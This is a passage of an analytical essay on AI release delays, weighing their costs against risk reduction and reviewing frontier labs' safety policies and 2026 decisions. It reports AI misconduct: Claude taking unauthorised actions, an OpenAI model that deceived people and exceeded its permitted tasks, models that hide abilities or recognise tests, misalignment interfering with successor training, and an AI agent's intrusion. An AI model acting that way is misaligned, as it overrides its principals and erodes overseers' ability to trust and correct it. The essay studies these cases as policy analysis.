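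When the state does not have a substitute from the start, the best policy in the main example is to give selected defenders a head start of 1.72 years and then release the weights with safeguards. Immediate release with safeguards is nearly as good, and keeping the model private is clearly worse than either. Commey warns against treating the 1.72 years as a recommendation, because the analysis capped head starts at two years. A head start helps only if defenders use it. At the example's rates, a typical defender has about a 72% chance of putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and the weights are released publicly. With slow defenders and quick attackers (rates of 0.5 and 4), a one-year head start would succeed only 11% of the time.

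Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Immediate release with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3%, private access in 18.3% and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. The share for private access rises from 7.7% with narrow ranges to 32.3% with wide ones.

The discount rate is fixed at a very high 35% a year in all these combinations, so a harm five years away counts for only about 17% of the same harm today. The model has a separate term for lasting damage, ΔI, but includes no method for estimating it. For a tail risk such as an engineered pandemic, that term could outweigh everything else in the calculation. The model also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, although a single leak could give both groups the AI model on the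 same day.

Nobody has measured the two values of λ. Commey's best illustration comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which disclosed an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026. When its staff asked commercial models to analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran on their own computers. Restrictions meant for attackers had delayed defenders during an emergency. But the company did find a substitute, and one incident doesn't show how often this happens or how many attacks the same safeguards prevent.

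Not everyone can use published weights. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 and recommended running it on at least 64 specialised chips, which a government agency could probably find but a small hospital probably could not. When Commey added delays between release and use to the main example, immediate release was better than a head start for selected defenders only if defenders in general could use the weights sooner than sophisticated attackers could.

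## How AI companies weigh release against restraint

AI companies mostly decide for themselves when a model is safe enough to release, and several have published policies on how they decide. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used to promise that it would hold a dangerous model back until it had adequate safeguards, however long that took. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with a duty to explain why the benefits of its models justify their risks. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, which depend on what its competitors are doing.

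### Anthropic's earlier promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards whenever a model crossed a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with a basic technical background make a biological weapon. These requirements did not depend on the model's benefits or on rival companies' safeguards. However, Anthropic could revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

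In May 2025, the month it first released models with its third level of safeguards, the company dropped the requirement that these safeguards stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It reasoned that the main danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from someone getting round the filters than from an employee stealing the model. The argument is sensible, but a requirement gives less protection if the company can loosen it shortly before having to meet it.

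The thresholds also became harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A threshold is very useful because it leaves little to the judgement of people who want to go ahead, but it loses much of that usefulness when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it.

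### What the policy now requires

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. In the report, the company analyses the absolute risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards, assesses the overall risk, and then makes a risk-benefit determination, explaining "whether, and if so why", it believes that "the identified risks are justified by corresponding benefits".

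Anthropic says the policy aims to make sure that the benefits of its models to the world exceed their costs, but the clause is closer to a duty to publish reasons than to a net-benefit test. It doesn't require a figure for the risks or the benefits, define which benefits count, or say what happens if the benefits fall short. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, approve the report and make the final decision about deployment.

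The determination doesn't have to come before a release either. Anthropic doesn't publish a Risk Report with each new model. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of the new model's risks, but that analysis need not mention benefits. A model released just after a Risk Report could therefore be in use for about six months before Anthropic had to explain why the model's benefits justified its risks.

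More requirements apply when Anthropic relies on marginal risk. If the company finds that AI systems like its own impose a high absolute risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own contribution is small, it must also describe:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors
- how this comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- the benefits, "if any", of keeping its existing models or advancing the frontier
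- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

The benefits in the third item include "considerations related to our mission" and the company's ability to contribute to safety research and policy. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the Risk Report. If it plays a smaller role, the company must still do the extra analysis but does not need their approval. The Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives who would otherwise approve the report, interprets the policy and therefore also judges whether marginal risk played a major role.

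Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if it adds little to existing risk, so the company cannot report only the marginal risk. But the policy does not require Anthropic to account for competitors' models when it describes the benefits, although the comparison of their capabilities with its own model's would supply much of the information needed.

The determination also leaves out the most useful comparison, between releasing now and releasing later. Suppose releasing a model now would bring benefits worth 100 and an expected harm of 40. The model would pass because its benefits exceed its risks. But if waiting six weeks to improve its filters would lose 5 of the benefits and halve the expected harm, the net benefit would rise from 60 to 75, so the company should wait. If the new filters reduced the harm only to 38, waiting would lower the net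 benefit to 57, and the company should release the model now.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls people who asked whether the benefits of AI in general were worth its risks, as if the probability of disaster were fixed. He considers this the wrong approach because developers can change the risk through their safeguards, training methods and willingness to hold a model back. If he is right, a risk-benefit determination should compare several release dates and sets of safeguards instead of approving or rejecting a single plan.

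### When Anthropic promises to delay

An appendix to the policy describes three situations in which Anthropic's obligations depend on its competitors.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
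| It has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, now or soon, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it has done so |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

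In the first situation, the promised delay can last only as long as Anthropic's lead. If Anthropic were five months ahead and needed eight months to make a model safe, the promise would expire before the work was finished. In the second, a single careless competitor with a highly capable model would release Anthropic from its promise.

The table has no row for a close race against competitors with weak safeguards. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen when it rewrote the policy but looked likely enough to prepare for. Its policy in that case is to explain its decision and, if marginal risk plays a major role, get approval from the board and the trust. In April 2026 it added that it remains free to pause in other circumstances too, a point readers had found unclear in the earlier text. Anthropic now says in the policy that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models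 safer.

A model is highly capable under the policy if it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times their cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if it observed or expected AI progress at twice the normal rate, probably because of automated research, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further. For example, if more computing power and better algorithms normally made AI training nine times as effective each year, doubling the rate would mean an 81-fold improvement in a year. The July revision excludes cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles slow it by as much, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged.

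On 10 November 2026, shortly before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic said in a filing with the US securities regulator that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Both statements can hold because the policy allows Anthropic to act on progress it expects but hasn't yet observed.

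This probably satisfies the first half of the first row, that Anthropic will soon have a highly capable model. The second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Anthropic can hardly have that evidence, since Amodei wrote later that month that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The promises in the table may therefore not have required any delay, even in the month when Anthropic announced that it had reached its most important threshold.

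### The case for staying in the race

Anthropic's main reason for giving up the earlier promise is that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the others would set the pace of development. The cautious company would also lose much of its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic now separates what it expects to achieve by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and commits only to the former.

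A commenter called RogerDearnaley, responding to StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), gave a version of the argument with numbers. Suppose AI development has about an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic gets there first and a 60% chance if someone else does. If Anthropic has a one-in-three chance of winning, staying in the race gives an overall chance of

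1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 60% = 66.7%

which is better than the 60% chance if it drops out. But Anthropic's participation may also make its rivals hurry. If they take more risks and their chance of a good outcome drops from 60% to 50%, the overall chance becomes 1/3 × 80% + 2/3 × 50% = 60%, and the advantage of staying has disappeared. The argument therefore depends on how rivals respond, as well as on Anthropic being more careful than they are.

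Amodei believes the response is favourable on balance. He calls his strategy the "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is possible and then makes its rivals want to copy it. When new employees tell him they joined Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that other companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. He acknowledges that being ahead accelerates the field, and that a company that isn't in the lead can still influence others, though less.

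In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) uses these admissions against Amodei, arguing that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence in order to run its race to the top, which encourages others to join both races. He considers Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think persuading rivals to adopt them is worth the extra speed. He also objects that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models in practice. The disagreement is mainly about future models, where evidence from present ones may not apply.

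### The February risk-benefit determination

Anthropic first used the new test in its February *Risk Report* (2026). The report lists the benefits of the company's models without adding them up, and most of these benefits concern the value of having Anthropic at the frontier of AI. The company then finds in a single paragraph that its work passes a "societal cost-benefit test".

Being at the frontier may well benefit society, for the reasons Amodei gives, but this benefit differs in kind from b in the formula for the cost of delay. A patient whose doctor uses Claude to find a diagnosis benefits directly, whereas a stronger position for Anthropic helps the public only if the company uses its influence well and a competitor in the same position would have used it less well. The competitor would presumably say the same about itself. Since they can't both be ahead, at least one of them would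 be wrong if both counted their own lead as a benefit to society.

The risk side is also hard to check. When Anthropic introduced version 3, it wrote that its Risk Reports would quantify risk, but it expresses important conclusions in words such as "very low". That could reasonably mean a chance of one in 1,000 or one in a million, and for a tail risk even a tenfold difference can reverse the decision.

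Anthropic argued in its risk report that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In the updated version of its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim, even though METR had also seen unpublished material.

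Surveying more of Anthropic's employees would not have helped much. They know the models well, but they share much of the same information and have similar reasons to think well of their company. The risk could still have been low despite METR's conclusion, since a badly supported claim can be true. But the risk-benefit determination can't be more reliable than the risk assessment it is based on.

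Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if a model is highly capable and the published report leaves out so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review. Reviewers must have experience in testing for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in Anthropic. They can comment on any weakness in the company's reasoning, which would include its claims about benefits, but none of them needs experience in estimating benefits. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending the report, and the board and the trust can make their own decision without waiting for them.

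### The August report and Model 2

The second report, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), covers a more dangerous set of models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend) from very low to low. It also reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon were not running on conversations with contractors. The February determination fell within this period, so the safeguards at the time were weaker than they should have been.

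Anthropic considers the expected harm from known misalignment to be low, and thinks it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour. If a model did have such a hidden flaw, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its other safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The argument therefore depends heavily on the company's ability to detect misalignment. Anthropic lists several ways detection could fail, for example if models hide some of their abilities or recognise tests more often than expected.

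A higher risk requires larger benefits to justify it. If the company's decision to continue was correct in both months, either the benefits also grew or they already exceeded the risk by a wide margin in February. The risk rose from "very low" to "low", but neither term has a number attached, so a reader cannot tell which explanation is right.

Anthropic also disclosed an internal model, Model 2, which it had no plans to release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that it is more capable than Claude Mythos 5. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) suggests that Model 2 might be too specialised to be much use to customers, too dangerous to release, or likely to help competitors catch up. He points out that relatively few customers had adopted Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, so Anthropic would lose less by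 holding back an even stronger model. The trust had not asked for an outside review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thinks it should next time.

The loss from withholding Model 2 depends on which of these explanations is right. If the model is useful mainly for Anthropic's own research, the public loses little directly. If it is a better general assistant that Anthropic considers too dangerous to release, customers lose the difference between Model 2 and the best model they can get elsewhere for as long as Model 2 stays private. None of the reports on Model 2 estimates that loss.

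Withholding a model from the public also doesn't remove all of its risks. In its August assessment, Anthropic judged that several kinds of misalignment were less likely to cause catastrophic harm among outside customers than inside the company, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors. Keeping a model for internal use therefore gives up much of the public benefit without removing the larger source of this risk. The case for withholding is stronger when the danger is misuse, because people who would use a model to do harm, such as terrorists, are more likely to be customers than employees.

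### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework keeps the company's thresholds but lets it relax the requirements attached to them. Before releasing a model with "high" capability in an area such as biological weapons, OpenAI must have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have actually changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and find that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

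These conditions are stricter in one respect than Anthropic's duty to explain itself, because they limit how far OpenAI can lower its standards. However, that limit depends on the least careful competitor. If that company has almost no protection against misuse, OpenAI can greatly weaken its own safeguards and still be more protective. The condition on overall risk then becomes the main limit, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met that condition.

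In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind warned that some safeguards have much less value to society if only one developer applies them, and that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it did not set out conditions for deciding when other companies' behaviour justified a change. The same concern led Anthropic to rewrite its policy a year later.

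Meta weighs benefits against risks for models below its "critical" threshold. Under its 2025 framework, a model is critical only if it would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta can't reduce that risk enough. The threshold therefore depends partly on what existing technology can do. Once another developer has released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta's model might no longer meet the uniqueness condition. Meta's requirement could then loosen without anyone there deciding to change it, whereas OpenAI would have to announce such a change.

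All of these clauses rely on the claim that others will supply the same capability anyway. As with chip exports, this argument depends on several premises, including that the substitute is equally good and arrives equally soon. OpenAI's requirement to confirm that the risks have changed comes closest to checking these premises. None of the four companies' policies requires an estimate of how many months the public would wait for a safer model or what it would lose in that time.

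### What the companies held back in 2026

OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived people more often and had trouble keeping to permitted tasks. OpenAI has acknowledged that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but the report gave no figure for what users lost when this one was cancelled.

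That loss was probably modest. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so its customers waited two to seven weeks longer for an improved model, depending on when in October the first one would have come out. In the meantime, they could use earlier models or a competitor's. In the formula's terms, both m and s were small. A model that tends to exceed its permissions could do lasting damage in a few weeks, so waiting seems reasonable even without a careful estimate.

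Anthropic's first major restraint of the autumn came after Claude took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to work on security, reliability and privacy. Product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet certain security criteria before returning to its old work. This is a better way to end a delay than a fixed date, because the delay lasts until the repair is done. Customers had to wait longer for the new features, whose value Axios does not report.

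In November, Amodei announced three further steps. Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up with development, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It had also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

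Anthropic's pause in general releases addresses misuse most directly, since the company wants better filters before it offers new models to everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released some models to selected partners first. If Anthropic does this during the pause, s will be smaller than if it withheld the models from everybody, although a small clinic is less likely to be selected than a large software company. Eadicicco's report does not estimate what customers who aren't selected would lose.

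Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the delay if necessary and was not responding to an incident.

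This is a loss of competitive position for Anthropic. In the passage on the delay, Amodei doesn't mention what patients, scientists or other users lose by getting the next model later, although he begins the essay by hoping that AI will help cure diseases. The two losses can be very different. If a rival offers an equally good model during those six weeks, Anthropic may lose many customers, while those customers lose almost nothing. If all the companies delayed by six weeks, none would fall behind, but every user would wait.

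It is also unclear how much the delay changed. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one group of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on the later stages of training. In that case, the delay would have added less than six weeks for additional safety work, or even no time at all. Another commenter replied that employees would probably expose such a pretence. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect even a real delay of this length to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

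In September, before these steps, Fortune (2026) described two leading AI companies as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing down so much that customers would leave for a more capable model. A company in that position has a reason to emphasise how much a delay hurts its business, because accepting a larger loss is better evidence of its commitment to safety. When it argues against a longer delay, it has a reason to emphasise what the public would lose. Both claims may be true, but these incentives make it more important to see how the company arrived at its estimates.

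### A speed limit in law

Restraint would weaken a company's competitive position less if a law bound all of its rivals. Fortune reported that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Amodei, signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a system that could slow frontier AI development if necessary. In his November essay, Amodei outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of frontier development. He would let states impose stricter rules in most areas.

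The 14-day wait is Anthropic's experimental first step towards the speed limit. It is meant to prevent AI models from building ever better successors without human guidance. Customers could still use a new model during the two weeks, so the wait may not affect them directly. But it would slow research, so they would get the next model later.

How much the wait sets back research depends on how much the new model would speed it up. If the new model would make researchers 20% faster, they could do 14 days' work in 11.7 days, so a 14-day wait sets them back by 2.3 days. If it would double their speed, the wait sets them back by seven. A fixed waiting period therefore has the most effect when each model greatly accelerates the next, which is when a speed limit is most needed. But even a seven-day setback would do little to slow such a process unless the company used the two weeks to look for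 dangers and stayed willing to extend the wait if it found any.

A legal version would need to define precisely which models advance the frontier and whether a project counts as research on capabilities or on safety. Much of the work could be both, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Companies would do the research in private, so a regulator could not easily tell whether they had waited. The evaluators Amodei wants inside the companies, with the same kind of access as employees, could check this better than an inspector who visits once a year.

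Such a law would not bind developers in China. Amodei says American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he opposes stopping AI development partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. If a company trained four new frontier models a year and each wait set it back by 2.3 days, it would lose about nine days a year, a small part of that lead. A rule that stopped research for several months after each model would set the company back much further. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

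## Whether a duty to count delay costs favours deployment

A regulator who must count the cost of delay will probably approve more products than one who ignores it, but that does not prove that the duty biases decisions. Suppose a regulator reviews 100 products, 60 of which would do more good than harm, and approves 40, all of them good. Once she must count the cost of delay, she approves 55, of which 53 are good. Wrongful refusals fall from 20 to 7, while wrongful approvals rise from 0 to 2. The duty has improved her decisions unless a wrongful approval does more than 6.5 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal.

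Bias is a systematic departure from the decision that full information would support. Full information means knowing the true odds of each harm, not the outcome, because most gambles on a tail risk end well. A regulator whose mistakes are equally serious in both directions is inaccurate but not biased.

Let C be the cost of delay, as before, and H the expected harm that the delay would prevent. With full information, a decision-maker would release the product when C is greater than H. In practice people give each side some weight, j for the cost of delay and k for the harm, and release when

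j × C > k × H

A regulator who gives the cost of delay a weight of 0.2 and the harm it prevents a weight of 0.8 releases a product only if the cost is more than four times the harm. If a duty to count delay costs raises the first weight to 1, she releases when the cost is more than 0.8 times the harm. That threshold slightly favours release, but it is much closer to the right one. An executive might start with a weight of 1 on the cost of delay and 0.2 on the harm, and release whenever the cost is more than a fifth of the harm. The duty can't correct that error, because the executive already counts the cost of delay in full. If the duty leads the executive to use estimates of that cost that are twice too high, the executive will release when the true cost is only a tenth of the harm.

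The argument that such a duty favours deployment has four premises:

- the cost of delay is easier to put in numbers than a tail risk
- numbers outweigh words when people decide
- the figures come from parties who gain from speed
- only the side that wants to restrict a product has to do the analysis

If tail risks are described in words rather than numbers, and people give those descriptions less weight, k falls. Inflated figures push j above 1. Requiring analysis from only one side does harm earlier in the process, because some justified restrictions never reach a decision.

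### Costs with prices and harms without them

Ackerman and Heinzerling (2002), in *Pricing the Priceless*, argued that cost-benefit analysis of environmental rules counts nearly all of the costs but only some of the benefits. A company can look up the price of a filter, but a healthy river or an avoided miscarriage has no market price. Analysts often leave such benefits out, which amounts to valuing them at zero. Ackerman and Heinzerling also objected to discounting future deaths. At a discount rate of 7% a year, a death 50 years from now counts for about 3% of a death today.

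People with very different politics have noticed the same gap. *Regulatory Benefits*, from the market-oriented Mercatus Center, points out that only a fraction of US regulations have their benefits valued in money. Reductions in tail risk are especially hard to value because analysts may disagree about the probability by a factor of 1,000.

However, Ackerman and Heinzerling mostly meant compliance costs, and the cost of delay is much harder to estimate. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) report in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* that US agencies analysing environmental rules routinely count equipment and running costs. The agencies do not count discouraged investment or slower innovation, which are the categories closest to the cost of delay. The NRC's 2026 licensing proposal followed this pattern.

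The premise therefore holds only for some products. After a successful trial of a heart drug, an analyst can estimate the benefit per month fairly well but may be unable to estimate the risk of a rare side effect. The benefit of a new AI model is very uncertain because nobody knows in advance what people will use it for. It is probably still less uncertain than the chance that the model helps someone start a pandemic, but many harms from AI, such as wrong answers or leaked personal data, are no harder to count than the benefits.

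### Sunstein's defence of counting

The best-known reply to Ackerman and Heinzerling came from Cass Sunstein, a law professor who later ran the White House office that reviews regulations. As Sunstein explains in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, American agencies usually value a benefit by what people would pay for it, and the EPA valued a life at about $6.1 million. Such figures come largely from wages. If workers demand an extra $610 a year to accept a one-in-10,000 risk of death, 10,000 workers together receive an extra $6.1 million for each expected death.

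Ackerman and Heinzerling consider this a poor guide to what society should do. Workers may not know the risks or have other jobs to choose from, and someone who breathes a factory's smoke has not agreed to the risk. Sunstein answers that regulators can't avoid trade-offs, and that looking at the numbers keeps them from panicking about vivid dangers while neglecting dull ones. *Your Money or Your Life*, his review in The New Republic of the book-length version of their argument, contrasts cost-benefit analysis with the precautionary principle. His main objection to that principle, there and in other work, is that precautions have risks of their own.

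Lead in petrol is a good test of the dispute. In 1985 the EPA calculated that the benefits of removing most of the remaining lead would far exceed the costs, and it sharply tightened the limit. Cost-benefit analysis thus led to a stricter rule even though President Reagan wanted less regulation. But Ackerman, Heinzerling and Rachel Massey later argued that the first cuts, in the 1970s, would have failed the same test, because scientists had not yet measured much of the harm. If they are right, a duty to weigh costs works well for old dangers but badly for new ones. Advanced AI is closer to lead in the 1970s, because much of its potential harm has not been measured either.

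Valuing lives by what people will pay also fails for the largest harms. At $6.1 million each, eight billion lives are worth about $49 quadrillion, roughly 400 times what the world produces in a year. Multiplying that total by a one-in-a-million risk of extinction gives an expected loss of $49 billion. But the wage figures concern small risks to individual workers, and they are probably meaningless when applied to everyone at once.

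Sunstein accepts that ordinary cost-benefit analysis has limits here. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposed an "anti-catastrophe principle" for when a catastrophe is possible but nobody can assign it a probability. He has also questioned how well willingness to pay measures welfare in an unequal society. Heinzerling and Ackerman, in *Wasting Away in Paretoville*, called those questions excellent but his answers "less satisfying".

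The two sides therefore disagree less about tail risks than their dispute suggests. Ackerman and Heinzerling are right that effects without a price tend to be left out of the total. But patients waiting for a drug are also left out if nobody has to count them, so this objection is a reason to describe the unpriced effects on both sides, not to ignore the cost of delay.

### Whether numbers beat words

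*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with about 23,000 participants. In some, participants chose between two employees, one more likely to earn promotion and the other more likely to stay with the company. The psychologists randomly picked one of these qualities to give as a number and presented the other in words or as a graphic. Participants tended to favour the employee who did better on the numbered quality. The same thing happened in consumer and policy choices, and in some tasks with real money at stake. Chang and colleagues attribute much of the effect to people finding numbers easier to compare than descriptions.

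This is strong evidence that quantifying only one side of a choice can distort it. A clear example would be a report that put the loss from delay at 1,440 life-years but described the risk of catastrophe only as "low".

The qualities in these experiments were fairly ordinary, but when an outcome is frightening, people can go to the other extreme and ignore the probability. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee asked students what they would pay to avoid a painful shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance of the shock and only $10 for a 99% chance. To avoid losing $20, they would typically pay $1 and $18 at the same odds. A vivid account of an engineered pandemic might therefore outweigh any figure for delayed benefits, even if the pandemic were extremely unlikely.

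Officials sometimes adopt a rule even when its estimated cost exceeds the benefits they can value. In January 2001 the EPA cut the permitted level of arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. It put the yearly cost at up to $206 million and the benefits it could value at no more than $198 million. The agency justified the difference by pointing to illnesses it expected the rule to prevent but could not quantify. The next administration suspended the rule, reviewed it and kept it.

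Numbers probably influence officials more when a court or a budget office can overrule the decision. The judges in the asbestos case allowed unquantified benefits to decide only close cases. An official who expects that kind of review has good reason to rely on what she can count, even if she finds the qualitative arguments more convincing.

### How accurate cost forecasts have been

Companies that want to avoid a rule tend to overstate what it will cost them. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) describes a 1997 review of industry forecasts for 12 environmental and workplace rules. All 12 forecasts were too high, and 11 were more than double the actual cost. Before the US began its trading scheme for sulphur dioxide, industry forecasts of the cost of cutting emissions went as high as $1,500 a ton. By the late 1990s, a permit to emit a ton sold for about $150.

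Regulators' forecasts have a better record. The published version of Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson's *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000) compared official forecasts for 28 rules with later estimates of their actual costs. The forecast of total cost was too high for 14 rules and too low for only three. The EPA and the workplace safety agency overestimated the cost per unit, such as the cost of removing a ton of pollution, about as often as they underestimated it.

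The difference arises because many rules achieved less than regulators had expected. If half of the factories ignore a rule, its total cost and the reduction in pollution are both half the forecast. A forecast that overstates costs and benefits in the same proportion does not favour either side.

Later reviews are more mixed. Simpson reports a 2005 review by the White House budget office, whose sample partly overlaps with that of Harrington and colleagues, and a 2006 review of British rules. Morgenstern's *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (2018) summarises newer American cases. Harrington and colleagues, the British reviewers and Morgenstern all treated a forecast as about right if it was within roughly 25% of the later estimate.

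| Review of official cost forecasts | Rules | Too high | About right | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | 28 | 14 | 11 (or unclear) | 3 |
| White House budget office, 2005 | 40 | 16 | 12 | 12 |
| British rules, 2006 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Morgenstern, 2018 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |

The six overestimates Morgenstern found seem like weaker evidence because five of them concern efficiency standards for household appliances. He also found that regulators had overestimated the benefits in 10 of 18 comparisons and underestimated them in six, and he warned that the sample was too small for statistical conclusions. In *The Real Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulations*, an interview published by Resources, he said there was "no iron law of overstatement".

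Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021), in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses*, examined studies of 13 EPA rules and could not say whether costs generally turn out higher or lower than forecast. The evidence suggested that forecasts of unit costs or market prices were too high for four rules and too low for another four, often only for certain plants or places. For 10 of the 13 rules, companies complied in ways the agency had not expected.

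Simpson adds a statistical reason for caution, which is that an unbiased forecast can still be too high most of the time. Suppose a rule has an 80% chance of costing $100 million and a 20% chance of costing $600 million. An unbiased forecast would be the average, $200 million, which will be too high four times out of five. Simpson tested 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes with a method that allows for this and found no clear sign of bias, but with so few pairs the test could easily have missed a moderate one.

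All of these reviews measure the cost of complying with a rule, not the cost of delay. The closest parallel is probably the American renewable fuel standard, for which the EPA had to predict how quickly a new technology would succeed. The agency expected companies to make large amounts of ethanol from grasses and farm waste. They did not, and the price of the credits that fuel companies needed implied costs up to 1,400% above the agency's estimate. An official who relies on a developer's account of a new product could overestimate its benefits in the same way.

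Fraas and colleagues also describe how errors can survive even when the regulator writes the analysis. Companies complain loudly when an agency underestimates their costs, but have little reason to point out an overestimate. A developer would have the same incentive when a regulator estimates the cost of delay. The premise is thus strong for figures that come straight from a company, and much weaker for figures that a regulator's economists have produced and others have checked.

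### Who has to do the analysis

US agencies have to analyse the costs and benefits of the major rules they propose, but not of leaving a dangerous product unregulated. Suppose an agency's economists can complete five analyses a year, and ten restrictions would each do more good than harm. At least five of those restrictions will have to wait, however accurate the analyses are. The EPA's ten years of work on asbestos suggests that an agency's capacity can be much lower than five analyses a year.

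The premise is true of products already on the market but false for most new medicines and reactors, where the company has the burden of proof and the regulator can refuse by asking for more evidence. A duty to estimate the cost of refusing would add some work for the regulator, which until then had less to do than the company. Such a duty could still go too far, as the SANDBOX bill does by making it more work for a regulator to refuse than to not respond.

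Anthropic's policy puts the burden of explanation on release, though a single paragraph was enough to meet it in February 2026.

### People who died waiting

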